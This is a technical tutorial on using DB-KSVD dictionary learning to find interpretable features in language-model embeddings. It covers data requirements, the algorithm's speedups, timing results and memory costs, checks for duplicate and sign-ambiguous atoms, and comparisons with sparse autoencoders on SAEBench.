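Sun and Huang (2025), in *Global Identifiability of Overcomplete Dictionary Learning via L1 and Volume Minimization*, give a requirement that looks much milder. In the notation used here (their m, k and s are d, m and k), n has to be of the order of

(m²/d) log(m²/d).

Ignoring the unknown constant, the short formula gives about 65,000 embeddings for 4,096 atoms and 1.4 million for 16,384. The result assumes random supports, Gaussian coefficients, fewer than d non-zero coefficients per embedding and no noise. It also concerns the global optimum of an objective different from K-SVD's, and no known algorithm is certain to find that optimum. The short formula treats the share of active atoms, k/m, as fixed. The full probability bound includes the square of this share, so the required n also grows with (m/k)². For 4,096 atoms and k = 20, this factor is about 42,000, so the required n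 is far larger than the figures above.

### What happened with 1.3 million embeddings

Valentin and colleagues trained their algorithm on Gemma-2-2B embeddings, using a new batch of 65,536 in each round, and tracked the reconstruction error on both the training data and a held-out batch. The error had mostly levelled off after about 20 of the 40 rounds, or 1.3 million embeddings, for both dictionary sizes and every k they tried. They describe the figure as an empirical observation, "not a rigorous sample complexity analysis".

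If the required n grew with m², the larger dictionary should have needed 16 times as many embeddings. But its error levelled off at the same point, which suggests that the amount of data was not the limiting factor. Each round also used a new batch, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more embeddings from the effect of more rounds. Twenty rounds on a smaller sample might have worked just as well.

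An error that has levelled off also doesn't show that the algorithm has found the true atoms. If the features "programming language" and "question" always occurred together, in varying amounts, any two different directions in the plane they span would reconstruct the embeddings equally well with two coefficients, so no amount of such data could identify the original pair. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that the classical recovery theorems require well-spread supports, and that the features of real networks violate this by occurring together. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) warns that a theorem applies to a model's activations only if its assumptions hold or another result covers their violation. A low error on new embeddings shows that the dictionary generalises, but a different dictionary might generalise just as well.

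In the DB-KSVD paper's theory, n has to grow with m², so the number of atoms an algorithm can recover grows only with √n. Four times as much data therefore supports twice as many atoms. The coherence condition lets k, the number of active concepts the algorithm can identify in each embedding, grow with √d, so four times the dimension allows about twice as many active concepts. The Stanford AI Lab post about DB-KSVD mistakenly says that these limits grow with the squares of n and d.

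### Starting values for a new model

The theory does not specify how many atoms a model needs. According to the Stanford post, the number depends on the data, since programming questions probably involve fewer concepts than scientific papers. The post mentions vocabulary size as a rough guide for language. The Oxford English Dictionary has about 273,000 headwords, while an Esperanto dictionary has only about 16,000 words. A learned dictionary may be useful even if it is incomplete. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) gives conditions under which a dictionary with too few atoms still recovers some of the true ones. It predicts that features found by small SAEs persist in larger ones, and that SAEs trained on different data learn overlapping features.

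A reasonable way to choose starting values is as follows:

1. Set m to about twice d, and plan a second run with four times as many atoms. The two dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B had 1.8 and 7.1 times as many atoms as dimensions.
2. Use the Welch bound to calculate the largest k with a guarantee for an ideal dictionary. Try about half this value, the value itself and twice the value.
3. Collect about a million embeddings from varied inputs, shuffle them and set one batch aside for validation. Valentin and colleagues recommend batches of 10 to 100 times d.
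4. Calculate nk/m, the average number of embeddings per atom. If it is only a few dozen, reduce m or collect more data.
5. Run the algorithm until the validation error levels off. Then repeat the run with batches twice as large and the same number of rounds. If the error falls noticeably, the first run had too little data.
6. Choose k using something other than reconstruction error. If labelled examples are available, test how well a few coefficients predict the labels. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that the value of k their own measure recommends for SAEs coincides with the best performance on this kind of test.
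7. Compare the atoms with those from the larger dictionary and from a separate sample of embeddings, ignoring their order and signs. Atoms that reappear are better candidates for real features than atoms that don't.

For a model with d = 1,024, this gives 2,048 atoms in the first run. The lowest possible coherence is 0.022 and the largest guaranteed k is 23, so 12, 24 and 48 are sensible values of k to try. Forty batches of 32,768 embeddings make 1.3 million, so at k = 24 each atom is used by about 15,000 embeddings on average. With 8,192 atoms in the second run, the limit on k falls to 17 and the average falls to about 3,800 embeddings per atom, which is plenty for common concepts but may be too few for rare ones.

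## Running K-SVD on millions of embeddings

K-SVD as Aharon and colleagues described it in 2006 is too slow for millions of embeddings. Valentin and colleagues estimate that one iteration on 65,536 Gemma-2-2B embeddings, with 4,096 atoms and k = 20, would take about 65,000 seconds (18 hours). At that rate, 40 iterations would take a month. Earlier efforts to speed up K-SVD went no further than datasets with hundreds of dimensions and tens of thousands of samples.

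DB-KSVD changes K-SVD in four ways. It computes the inner products for matching pursuit in advance, updates many atoms at once, computes only the part of each SVD it needs, and uses a new batch of embeddings in every iteration. The "double batch" in its name refers to the batches of atoms and embeddings.

### Looking up inner products

At every step, matching pursuit needs the inner product of the residual with every atom. Computing these directly takes dm multiplications, or 9.4 million for 4,096 atoms. However, when the algorithm subtracts a·dⱼ from the residual, the inner product with any other atom dᵢ changes by exactly a⟨dᵢ, dⱼ⟩. The whole list of inner products, Dᵀr, therefore follows from the previous one:

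Dᵀr ← Dᵀr − a·Dᵀdⱼ.

The vector Dᵀdⱼ is a column of DᵀD, the matrix of inner products between all pairs of atoms. This matrix is the same for every embedding in the iteration, so DB-KSVD computes it once, along with DᵀY, which holds the starting inner products for all the embeddings. Each pursuit step then finds the largest entry in a list of m numbers, looks up a column of DᵀD and subtracts a multiple of that column from the list.

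In the earlier example with atoms a, b and c, the embedding (1, 1, 0) has inner products 1, 1 and 1.33 with the atoms. Matching pursuit picks c, whose column of DᵀD is (0.67, 0.67, 1). Subtracting 1.33 times this column from the inner products gives 0.11, 0.11 and 0, which are the new residual's inner products with the atoms. The algorithm gets these values without computing the residual.

With k = 20, this reduces the work per embedding from about 190 million multiplications to about 10 million, and the codes are the same apart from rounding. It requires memory for the two matrices and a fixed amount of setup work, so it saves computation only when many embeddings share a dictionary. Rubinstein and colleagues used the same idea for OMP in 2008. For 512 atoms in 256 dimensions, they counted about 30 times as many operations as ordinary OMP to code a single vector, but one seventh as many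 to code 100,000 vectors.

Matching pursuit can pick the same atom more than once, so DB-KSVD counts distinct atoms instead of steps and stops when the next step would add a (k + 1)th atom.

### Updating atoms in parallel

The original algorithm updates one atom at a time, so it cannot spread the updates across multiple processors. DB-KSVD shuffles the atoms and divides them into groups, with one atom for each worker (a processor thread). All the workers start from the same dictionary and codes, and each updates its own atom. They then exchange results before starting the next group. With 128 workers, 4,096 atoms take 32 rounds of updates instead of 4,096.

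Updating a group of atoms at once gives a different result from K-SVD, because each update is computed without the changes to the other atoms in the group. If two atoms are used only by the same single embedding, which has error e, K-SVD's first update removes all of e and the second has nothing left to correct. When both atoms are updated at once, each corrects for the whole of e, and the error becomes −e. With three atoms it becomes −2e, so the squared error is four times its original value. Simultaneous updates therefore lose K-SVD's guarantee that an atom update never raises the error.

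How often this happens depends on the group size. When an embedding uses a given atom, each of its other k − 1 atoms has a 127 in 4,095 chance of being in the same group. On average, 0.6 of these other atoms share the group for k = 20, and 2.5 do for k = 80. With 16,384 atoms and k = 20, the average is 0.15. Shuffling the atoms in every iteration also prevents the same pair from colliding each time. As a side effect, the dictionary depends slightly on the number of workers, and only a run with a single worker follows the original sequential scheme.

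Tests of updating all atoms at once have given conflicting results. Aharon and colleagues found that it gave worse solutions and typically needed more than four times as many iterations. Irofti and Dumitrescu, in *GPU Parallel Implementation of the Approximate K-SVD Algorithm Using OpenCL*, found the opposite for approximate K-SVD on 64-pixel image patches. After 200 iterations, the fully parallel version had a lower error in 14 of 15 settings, although its error fluctuated at the beginning. Their follow-up, *Overcomplete Dictionary Learning with Jacobi Atom Updates* (2015), suggests that the larger, less coordinated changes help the algorithm escape local minima. On artificial data with a known dictionary, they found hardly any difference.

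Neither result settles what happens with thousands of dimensions. DB-KSVD's groups are a compromise between the two schemes, and Valentin and colleagues report that the groups do not significantly slow convergence in practice.

### Finding only the top singular vector

An atom update uses only the first left singular vector of the error matrix E. DB-KSVD finds this vector without a full SVD by forming the d × d matrix EEᵀ, whose top eigenvector is the same vector. In the earlier example with two embeddings, E has columns (3, 1) and (1, 3), so EEᵀ has columns (10, 6) and (6, 10). Its top eigenvector is (1, 1)/√2, as before, with eigenvalue 16, the square of the singular value 4. Multiplying Eᵀ by the new atom then gives the new coefficients.

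An iterative solver finds this eigenvector by multiplying trial vectors by the matrix until the result converges to a set tolerance, so this change reduces accuracy very little.

Forming EEᵀ takes the most computation, at 1.7 billion multiplications for an atom used by 320 embeddings. The solver could avoid this by multiplying each trial vector by Eᵀ and then by E, which takes only about 1.5 million multiplications per repetition. Valentin and colleagues tried this but saw no benefit, and they suspect that one large, highly optimised matrix product runs faster than many small ones. When an atom has fewer embeddings than dimensions, the solver could instead use the smaller matrix EᵀE, which has the same non-zero eigenvalues.

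### New embeddings in each iteration

The fourth change is to load a new batch of embeddings for every iteration, so the computation per iteration depends on the size of the batch, not the size of the dataset. K-SVD recomputes all the codes in each iteration anyway, so discarding the old ones loses little. But each embedding appears only once, which rules out Aharon and colleagues' suggestion of comparing an embedding's new code with its earlier one and keeping the better.

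A more serious drawback is that K-SVD fits rare concepts poorly when it runs on batches. It has no step size, so each update replaces the atom with the best fit to the current batch, regardless of earlier batches. In a batch of 65,536 embeddings with k = 20, each atom is used by an average of 320 embeddings if there are 4,096 atoms, and 80 if there are 16,384. But a concept that occurs in one token per 100,000 appears less than once per batch on average. If only one embedding in the batch uses an atom, the best fit reproduces that embedding's column of E exactly, including whatever is unrelated to the concept. An SAE's decoder is also trained in batches, but it moves only a small step each time, so it averages over many of them.

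### Cost and memory

With a batch of b embeddings, Valentin and colleagues give the cost of one iteration, up to constant factors, as

dm(m + b) + d²(kb + m).

The first term in the brackets is the computation needed for coding, mainly for DᵀD and DᵀY, and the second is the computation needed to update the atoms. For Gemma-2-2B with b = 65,536, m = 4,096 and k = 20, coding takes about 0.7 trillion multiplications and the updates take 7 trillion.

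Increasing k to 80 raises the number of operations in the updates to 28 trillion, because each atom then has four times as many embeddings to fit. Increasing m to 16,384 hardly changes that number, because there are four times as many atoms but each has a quarter as many embeddings, though it raises the number for coding to 3.1 trillion. Coding takes more operations than the updates above roughly 32,000 atoms for k = 20, and above 83,000 for k = 80. Once m is much larger than b, doubling the number of atoms quadruples the operations needed for coding. These counts are only a rough guide to running time, since processors carry out some operations much faster than others. Valentin and colleagues report that the two steps take about equally long in practice.

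The algorithm needs about 80 GB of memory with 128 workers, almost all of it for the error matrices. Each worker reserves space for a d × b matrix in case every embedding in the batch uses its atom. This takes 0.6 GB per worker, or 77 GB in total, although the average atom is used by 320 embeddings and needs only 3 MB. Halving the batch size or the number of workers therefore roughly halves the memory.

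### The published recipe

Valentin and colleagues trained their Gemma-2-2B dictionaries as follows:

1. Run the model on text from the Pile Uncopyrighted, a large public collection, and save the 2,304-dimensional embeddings from layer 12.
2. Shuffle them. Since 2.6 million embeddings take up 24 GB, the group put them in a large buffer and gradually wrote them to a file in random order. Otherwise a batch might come from only a few documents.
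3. Start with random atoms. Draw each coordinate uniformly between −½ and ½, then scale each atom to length one.
4. Load 65,536 new embeddings and code them with matching pursuit.
5. Update all the atoms in shuffled groups of 128, one per worker. The group used a solver called the Arnoldi method to find the eigenvectors. They warn that ARPACK, a widely used alternative, does not work well when several workers call it at once.
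6. Measure the reconstruction error and the variance explained, both on the current batch and on a fixed validation batch.
7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 until there have been 40 iterations.

They ran this on a rented Google Cloud machine with 128 virtual processors. Smaller problems need far less computing power. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) describes a run with 237,000 embeddings of 384 dimensions, 512 atoms and k = 8. The run made three passes over the data in batches of 8,192, and the dictionary explained over 90% of the variance in a held-out batch. At that batch size, the error matrix takes up only 13 MB per worker.

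The group's code is a package for the programming language Julia. Its GitHub page, *KSVD.jl* by RomeoV, explains how to call it from Python through a library called juliacall. With the package installed and the embeddings saved as a NumPy array with one row per embedding, a basic run looks like this:

```python
import os
# These settings must come before the import of juliacall.
os.environ["PYTHON_JULIACALL_HANDLE_SIGNALS"] = "yes"
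os.environ["PYTHON_JULIACALL_THREADS"] = "auto"

import numpy as np
import juliacall
jl = juliacall.Main
jl.seval("using KSVD")

Y = np.load("embeddings.npy").astype(np.float32).T   # now d rows, n columns
res = jl.ksvd(Y, 4096, 20)                           # m = 4096, k = 20
D = np.array(res.D)                                  # one atom per column
X = res.X                                            # sparse codes, m rows, n columns
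```

The transpose is needed because KSVD.jl expects one embedding per column, while Python programs usually store one per row. Without the thread setting, Julia may not use all the processors. As a side effect, the signal setting stops Ctrl-C from interrupting Python in the usual way.

Passing all 2.6 million embeddings as a single batch is not a good idea because, by the memory formula, the error matrices for 128 workers would take up about 3 TB. The package provides the two halves of an iteration as separate functions, `sparse_coding` and `ksvd_update`, so a loop can load a batch, call both functions and carry the updated dictionary over to the next batch.

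### How fast it is

Valentin and colleagues timed single iterations with 65,536 embeddings and report the fastest of five trials. The table gives the times in seconds, and the last column compares the processor-only version with the estimate for the 2006 algorithm.

| Atoms | k | Processors only | With a GPU | 2006 algorithm (estimate) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 20 | 5.47 | 11.4 | 65,000 | 12,000 |
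| 4,096 | 40 | 10.9 | 24.0 | 100,000 | 9,200 |
| 4,096 | 80 | 338 | 486 | 160,000 | 470 |
| 16,384 | 20 | 17.1 | 23.2 | 74,000 | 4,300 |
| 16,384 | 40 | 21.5 | 31.8 | 130,000 | 6,000 |
| 16,384 | 80 | 42.0 | 72.8 | 260,000 | 6,200 |

The Stanford AI Lab post describes a 10,000-fold speed-up, from 30 days to 8 minutes. That speed-up is about right for 4,096 atoms with k = 20 or 40, but with k = 80 it is closer to 500-fold. The 8 minutes is also longer than the fastest time in the table implies, since 40 iterations at 5.47 seconds each take only 3.6 minutes. Forty iterations on the machine with a GPU would take 7.6 minutes, so the 8-minute figure may come from that machine.

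The 30-day runtime for the 2006 algorithm is an extrapolation from a timing on a smaller problem, so the speed-ups are only as reliable as that estimate. The 2006 algorithm is also an easy baseline to beat, because it lacks the improvements that Rubinstein and colleagues published in 2008. A comparison with their version would show more clearly how much DB-KSVD adds.

The jump from 11 to 338 seconds at 4,096 atoms is hard to explain. By the cost formula, doubling k should roughly double the time, but it rose about 31-fold. Valentin and colleagues attribute the jump to wider error matrices, since each atom then has about 1,280 embeddings to fit. But a larger test with 16,384 atoms had about the same number of embeddings per atom, and its iteration took 433 seconds. With four times as many atoms and matrices of the same width, it should have taken over 1,300 seconds, so width cannot be the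 whole explanation. It is therefore worth timing one iteration with the intended settings before planning a run.

The larger test used batches of 1,048,576 embeddings:

| Atoms | k | Processors only (seconds) | With a GPU (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 20 | 1,428 | 185 |
| 4,096 | 40 | 2,797 | 292 |
| 4,096 | 80 | 5,495 | 536 |
| 16,384 | 20 | 433 | 313 |
| 16,384 | 40 | 2,779 | 649 |
| 16,384 | 80 | 6,156 | 1,243 |

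With the large batches, the machine with a GPU ran iterations up to ten times faster, but with the smaller batches it was always slower. The comparison doesn't isolate the GPU's effect, because that machine also had fewer processors (96 instead of 128) and used only 48 workers for the large batches. Its GPU was an NVIDIA T4, a modest model from 2018.

Large batches are also inefficient without a GPU. With 4,096 atoms and k = 20, a batch 16 times as large took 261 times as long. Splitting the same data into 16 small batches would have taken about a minute and a half instead of 24 minutes, and would have updated the atoms 16 times instead of once.

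### How many atoms are feasible

The largest dictionary that Valentin and colleagues report has 16,384 atoms. SAEs can be much larger. Google's Gemma Scope collection includes SAEs with up to 524,288 atoms for the same layer of Gemma-2-2B. The largest SAE by Templeton and colleagues has 34 million features. About 65% of these were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, but that still leaves about 12 million that were.

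Memory is the first obstacle for the current code. The matrix DᵀD has m² entries, so it takes up 1.1 GB for 16,384 atoms, 1.1 TB for 524,288, and 4.5 petabytes for 34 million. This is a limit of the implementation, because matching pursuit could compute each column when needed instead of storing the matrix, although every step would then take dm multiplications again. The 77 GB of mostly empty error matrices are also specific to this implementation.

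K-SVD refits each atom to the embeddings that use it, so a larger dictionary needs larger batches, however efficient the code. With 524,288 atoms, k = 20 and batches of 65,536, an average atom would have only 2.5 embeddings to fit in each iteration. To give each atom 80 embeddings, as in the run with 16,384 atoms, a batch would need 2.1 million embeddings, and 40 iterations would need 84 million. That is far fewer than the 8 billion tokens used to train the widest Gemma Scope SAEs. By the cost formula, each iteration would take about 330 times as many multiplications as with 16,384 atoms. At the speed of the published run, 40 iterations would take between two and three days. This estimate is optimistic, given how much large batches slowed the code down, but it suggests that such a run would be possible with a lot of computation.

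Wide dictionaries can be trained even when each code is searched for separately. In *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of 16,384 to 524,288 atoms on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using 50 million tokens and an iterative method with no trained encoder. The accuracy of detecting a concept from a single feature rose from 77.1% to 78.9% over this range. However, their method updates the atoms by a form of gradient descent, so it does not show that K-SVD's update would work at that width.

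*CoSpaDi* (2025), which uses K-SVD to compress language model weights, also found the atom updates to be the main difficulty. They took up most of the running time because they happen one after another. *COMPOT* (2026), another compression method, avoids separate updates by keeping all the atoms orthogonal, so that a single SVD can refit the whole dictionary. But this allows no more atoms than dimensions, so it can't be used to find features in superposition.

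*LLM Inference in a Flash!* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses dictionaries to compress the vectors that a language model stores while it generates text. It describes K-SVD and MOD as "often prohibitively expensive and difficult to scale" for language model activations, and trains the atoms by gradient descent instead, keeping a greedy search much like matching pursuit. That judgement fits the 2006 algorithm but is too pessimistic for DB-KSVD with up to 16,384 atoms, which completes 40 iterations in less than half an hour in most of the published settings.

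## Checking the dictionary for duplicate atoms and sign problems

Two faults can make atoms hard to interpret while leaving the reconstruction error almost unchanged. Several atoms may point in nearly the same direction, which makes the choice between them arbitrary. An atom may also have positive coefficients for one kind of input and negative coefficients for another, so no single label fits it.

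### Duplicate atoms

To look for duplicates, Valentin and colleagues computed each atom's cosine similarity with every other atom and kept the largest value. They plotted histograms of these values for their Gemma-2-2B dictionaries with 4,096 atoms and for comparable SAEs. Random atoms in 2,304 dimensions would have a largest similarity of only about 0.08. The K-SVD atoms were more alike than the SAE atoms, especially at small k. The histograms also had a spike near 1, which came from atoms with an almost exact copy elsewhere in the dictionary.

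With 16,384 atoms, the similarities were fairly low and the problem largely disappeared. The reason is not obvious, because the lowest possible coherence rises slightly as the dictionary grows and each atom has fewer embeddings to fit, both of which might make larger dictionaries worse. It is safest to measure the similarities in every new dictionary.

When two atoms are nearly identical, a small change in the embedding can move the whole coefficient from one to the other. Suppose a dictionary has two "programming" atoms, a = (1, 0) and b = (0.99, 0.14), with a cosine similarity of 0.99. For the embedding (2, 0.1), the inner products are 2.00 with a and 1.99 with b, so matching pursuit selects a. For (2, 0.2), they are 2.00 and 2.01, so it selects b.

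If k is 2 and we refit the coefficients by least squares, as OMP does, the codes are no more stable. The embedding (2, 0.1) becomes 1.29a + 0.71b, while (2, −0.1) becomes 2.71a − 0.71b. The two embeddings are almost the same, but the coefficient of b changes sign.

Duplicates also make atoms harder to describe. If atom a is active for only some of the texts about programming, and its duplicate b for the rest, then "programming" is too broad a description of either atom. A reader who relied on it would expect a to be active in many texts where the algorithm happened to use b.

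We can tell duplicates from atoms for related concepts by deleting one atom of a pair, recomputing the sparse codes for a held-out batch, and checking whether the reconstruction error rises. If the error hardly changes, the two atoms were duplicates.

### Matryoshka structuring

Aharon and colleagues originally replaced one of the two atoms with a badly reconstructed data vector. Valentin and colleagues instead tried Matryoshka structuring, which other researchers had already applied to SAEs. It divides the atoms into ordered groups and fits each group to what the earlier groups leave unexplained. For 4,096 atoms, the groups contain 256, 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 atoms. The groups share k equally, so with k = 20 each may use four atoms per embedding.

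One iteration works as follows:

1. Code the embeddings using only the first 256 atoms, with at most k/5 non-zero coefficients each.
2. Update these 256 atoms in the usual way.
3. Subtract the first group's reconstruction from the embeddings. This leaves the residual matrix E₁ = Y − D₁X₁, where D₁ and X₁ are the first group's atoms and codes.
4. Code and update the second group in the same way, with E₁ in place of the embeddings.
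5. Subtract the second group's reconstruction as well, and continue until every group has had its turn.

The groups differ in size but have equal shares of k, so atoms in smaller groups are active more often. In a batch of 65,536 embeddings with k = 20, an atom in either of the first two groups has an average of 1,024 embeddings to fit, while an atom in the last group has 128. This makes the early groups more likely to learn common patterns and the later groups more likely to learn rarer ones.

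The procedure should also discourage duplicates. Once the first group has removed the "programming" direction from an embedding, a second programming atom in a later group has little left to fit. Two atoms in the same group can still become duplicates, and a later group may learn a copy if the first group often uses its four coefficients for other directions.

Valentin and colleagues found that the group structure made the atoms of the 4,096-atom dictionaries much less similar to one another, and saw the same trend in SAEs. They use the groups only for training. To evaluate a dictionary, they run one matching pursuit over all the atoms, which can assign its k coefficients to atoms from any group.

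The structured dictionaries with 4,096 atoms also scored better when a language model wrote explanations of the atoms. Valentin and colleagues suggest that lower coherence is the reason. This is plausible, because duplicates split a concept between atoms, but their experiment cannot establish it. Matryoshka structuring also changes the order of training, the residuals each atom fits and the number of coefficients available to it, and any of these could improve the explanations. Valentin and colleagues also say they cannot tell whether the benefit comes from better codes or better atoms.

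With 16,384 atoms, where coherence was already low, structuring the dictionary did not clearly improve the explanations. This fits the hypothesis, but the benefit could also depend on dictionary size for some other reason. A more direct test would be to remove the duplicates from an ordinary K-SVD dictionary, change nothing else, and score the explanations again.

### What a negative coefficient can mean

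K-SVD lets coefficients be negative, whereas most SAEs do not. When Valentin and colleagues used matching pursuit to code embeddings from the DINOv2 vision models, about 50% of the coefficients were negative with K-SVD dictionaries, compared with about 5% with SAE dictionaries. The coding method was the same, so the difference comes from the atoms. An SAE can only add its atoms during training, so they come to point towards the patterns they represent. K-SVD can subtract them just as easily. (The 50% also suggests that the group's program uses the absolute value missing from the paper's formula for matching pursuit. Without it, nearly all coefficients would be positive.)

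A negative coefficient can have at least four explanations:

- **The atom points the wrong way.** An atom's sign is arbitrary, so K-SVD may have learned the direction opposite to "dog" and given it a negative coefficient for every dog.
- **The atom has two opposite meanings.** It might have positive coefficients for "man" and negative ones for "woman".
- **The atom has two unrelated meanings.** If two concepts rarely occur together, one atom can serve both, with a different sign for each.
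- **The coefficient corrects an earlier choice.** Take the earlier dictionary with "programming" at (1, 0), "island" at (0, 1) and "coffee" at (0.6, 0.8), and the embedding (0.5, 0.9). Matching pursuit first chooses coffee, with a coefficient of 1.02. This overshoots in the programming direction, so the next step gives programming a coefficient of −0.11. Yet the embedding itself has a positive inner product with the programming atom.

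We have to count the signs for each atom separately because the overall figure of 50% negative coefficients could arise in different ways. Half the atoms might have only negative coefficients and the other half only positive ones, in which case reversing the first half would solve the problem. But if every atom had equal numbers of both, reversing atoms would achieve nothing.

### Labelling an atom with two signs

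The usual way to label an atom is to collect the inputs with the largest coefficients and look for what they have in common. When an atom's coefficients have both signs, ranking by value misses inputs with large negative coefficients, while ranking by absolute value can mix inputs whose coefficients have opposite signs.

Valentin and colleagues deal with this by taking the mean of each atom's non-zero coefficients before selecting its strongest examples. If the mean is negative, they reverse the signs of both the atom and its coefficients. This corrects an atom that points the wrong way, but if both its positive and negative sides matter, one of them still has no label.

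The label may even describe the less common side. Suppose an atom has a coefficient of 1 for 70 images of dogs and −3 for 30 images of mushrooms. The mean is −0.2, so the method flips the atom's sign. The mushrooms become its strongest examples, and the dogs, which account for 70% of its uses, do not appear among them. When the mean is close to zero, a slightly different sample of images could also change which sign the method chooses.

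*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* ignores sign when it measures how much a model relies on each atom. It counts an atom as active whenever its coefficient is not zero, and averages the coefficients' absolute values. This is reasonable for measuring an atom's total influence, but it combines positive and negative coefficients, which may have different meanings.

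### Opposite atoms

Because coefficients can be negative, we should also look for duplicates among opposite atoms. If one atom is d and another is −d, then 2 times the first equals −2 times the second, so the choice between them is as arbitrary as between two copies. The histograms would miss such a pair because its cosine similarity is −1, and they show only each atom's largest similarity without taking the absolute value. The DB-KSVD paper uses the absolute value in its definition of coherence, but not in this measurement.

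With the dictionary `D` from the earlier code, both versions take a few lines:

```python
G = D.T @ D                          # cosine similarity of every pair of atoms
np.fill_diagonal(G, 0)               # ignore each atom's similarity to itself
largest = G.max(axis=0)              # the published measure
largest_abs = np.abs(G).max(axis=0)  # also finds opposite atoms
```

For K-SVD, the right measure of duplication counts opposite atoms as redundant, because codes can be negative and a single atom can represent movement in either direction. An SAE with non-negative codes needs two opposite atoms to do this. The published histograms may therefore understate how redundant K-SVD is compared with SAEs.

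### Evidence from signed sparse autoencoders

Some recent SAEs also allow negative coefficients and offer evidence on what the two sides of an atom tend to mean. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, keep the k coefficients with the largest absolute values, which gives the same kind of code as K-SVD. They argue that an ordinary SAE wastes atoms by representing each two-sided concept twice. In their main example, one feature is positive for "man" and negative for "woman" in otherwise identical sentences. Their SAE also reconstructed embeddings better than two kinds of non-negative SAE at most of the sparsity levels they tested.

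Part of that advantage is expected, because a comparison at equal m favours the signed method. With signed codes, 4,096 atoms provide the same directions as 8,192 atoms with non-negative codes. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues, 2026) compared a signed SAE with a non-negative one twice as wide, at three places in each of two language models. With about 64 active features per token, the share of variance explained by the two SAEs differed by at most about 0.02.

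They also tested whether the positive and negative sides of a feature have opposite meanings. They sampled 150 features that were active with both signs and gave two language models 12 text excerpts from each side. The models described each side and then judged how the two were related. They reached a consensus on 135 features, of which only two (1.5%) had sides with opposite meanings. The sides were unrelated in 64% of cases, about the same as for randomly paired sides (65%) and for features from the AbsTopK method (59%). The "man" and "woman" feature therefore seems to be an exception.

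The judges agreed with each other only moderately, and when they saw two sets of excerpts from the same side of a feature, they recognised a relationship in 75% of cases. But a 25% miss rate is too low to explain why the real features did no better than random pairs.

Even so, the two sides often had opposite effects on the model. Wieciech and colleagues set a feature's coefficient strongly positive, then strongly negative, and compared the resulting shifts in the model's next-word predictions. On a scale where 1 means exactly opposite shifts and −1 means identical ones, their features scored 0.83 on average. Random directions scored between −0.35 and −0.49, because pushing the model either way did similar damage. A signed feature can therefore be useful for steering the model even if nobody can name a concept it measures.

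Neither group tested K-SVD, but AbsTopK uses the same kind of signed sparse code. Wieciech and colleagues found that at five of the six places, at least 98% of AbsTopK's features were regularly active with both signs. It would be unwise to assume that K-SVD's negative coefficients come mainly from atoms that point the wrong way, or that the negative side of an atom means the opposite of the positive side.

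Another option is to forbid negative coefficients. *K-SVD and its Non-Negative Variant for Dictionary Design* (Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein, 2005) describes a version that forces both the atoms and the coefficients to be non-negative. After each SVD, it sets negative entries to zero and alternately refits the atom and its coefficients. Transformer embeddings have negative coordinates, so here the restriction should apply only to the coefficients. Matching pursuit would then choose the atom with the largest positive inner product. Each atom would need only one label, but a pair of opposite concepts would need two atoms, as in an ordinary SAE.

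### A checklist

The thresholds below are rules of thumb.

1. **Error on held-out data.** Measure the average relative error, ‖y − Dx‖/‖y‖, and the variance explained on embeddings that played no part in training. Valentin and colleagues compute the unexplained share of the variance for each of the d coordinates, average these shares and subtract the result from 1. This measure ignores any constant error, so it can look good while the relative error is poor. If both measures are much worse than on the training data, the atoms probably had too few embeddings to fit.
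2. **Unused and overused atoms.** Count how many held-out embeddings use each atom and compare this with the average, nk/m. Check an atom with no uses on a larger sample before deleting it, in case its concept is rare. An atom that appears in nearly every code may represent the average embedding, because K-SVD has no constant vector b like an SAE's. Subtracting the mean from all embeddings before training avoids this.
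3. **Coherence.** Find each atom's largest absolute similarity and inspect all pairs above 0.9. Try deleting one atom from each pair. If there are many duplicates, train again with Matryoshka structuring or more atoms.
4. **Sign balance.** For each atom, compute the share of its non-zero coefficients that have the less common sign. If it is below about 5%, reverse the atom if necessary so that most coefficients are positive, and label it as usual. Otherwise, collect the strongest positive and negative examples separately and give each side its own label.
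5. **Agreement between two runs.** Train a second dictionary on the same embeddings from different random atoms. Pair up the atoms of the two dictionaries by absolute similarity, using each atom only once so that duplicates do not inflate the result. Treat atoms without a close match with suspicion. SAEs are known to have this problem too, as Wieciech and colleagues note. A close match is encouraging but not conclusive, since both runs may have blended the same two features.

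## Testing the atoms of language models against sparse autoencoders

The checks so far cover only the dictionary and its codes. They don't show whether an atom matches a concept, or whether changing its coefficient changes what the model does. To test this, Valentin and colleagues used *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for comparing SAEs. They ran six of its eight tests, leaving out one on erasing a model's knowledge of dangerous biology and one on whether different classes of text have separate atoms.

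### The dictionaries compared

Valentin and colleagues tested their Gemma-2-2B dictionaries at both sizes and reported results with 4,096 atoms for the much smaller Pythia-160M. They used the same three values of k throughout, with and without Matryoshka structuring.

The SAEs came from SAEBench's own collection of more than 200. Karvonen and colleagues trained them on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 8 of Pythia-160M. Besides the standard ReLU SAE and the TopK SAE, both described earlier, the collection has five other types, which differ mainly in how they keep the codes sparse:

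- **BatchTopK** applies TopK's limit to a whole batch, so some embeddings get more than k coefficients and others fewer.
- **JumpReLU** sets every coefficient below a learned threshold to zero.
- **Gated** SAEs decide whether an atom is active separately from how large its coefficient is.
- **P-anneal** changes the penalty during training until it is close to counting the non-zero coefficients.
- **Matryoshka BatchTopK** adds ordered groups of atoms to BatchTopK.

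### Reconstruction and descriptions

**Loss recovered** measures how well the language model works when it has to use the reconstructions. The test replaces the embeddings at one layer with their reconstructions and lets the model predict the next token as usual. If H is the model's normal prediction loss, H* its loss with the reconstructions and H₀ its loss with all the embeddings set to zero, the score is

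(H₀ − H*) / (H₀ − H).

A score of 1 means that the model predicts as well as before. But setting a whole layer to zero makes the predictions so bad that even a mediocre reconstruction can score close to 1. For example, if the loss is normally 2.5, 12.5 with zeros and 2.7 with the reconstructions, the score is 0.98. The 0.2 increase in loss still means that the model gives the correct next token about 18% less probability on average. The score also doesn't measure whether the atoms are meaningful. Karvonen and colleagues point out that principal component analysis reconstructs embeddings perfectly if it uses as many components as there are dimensions.

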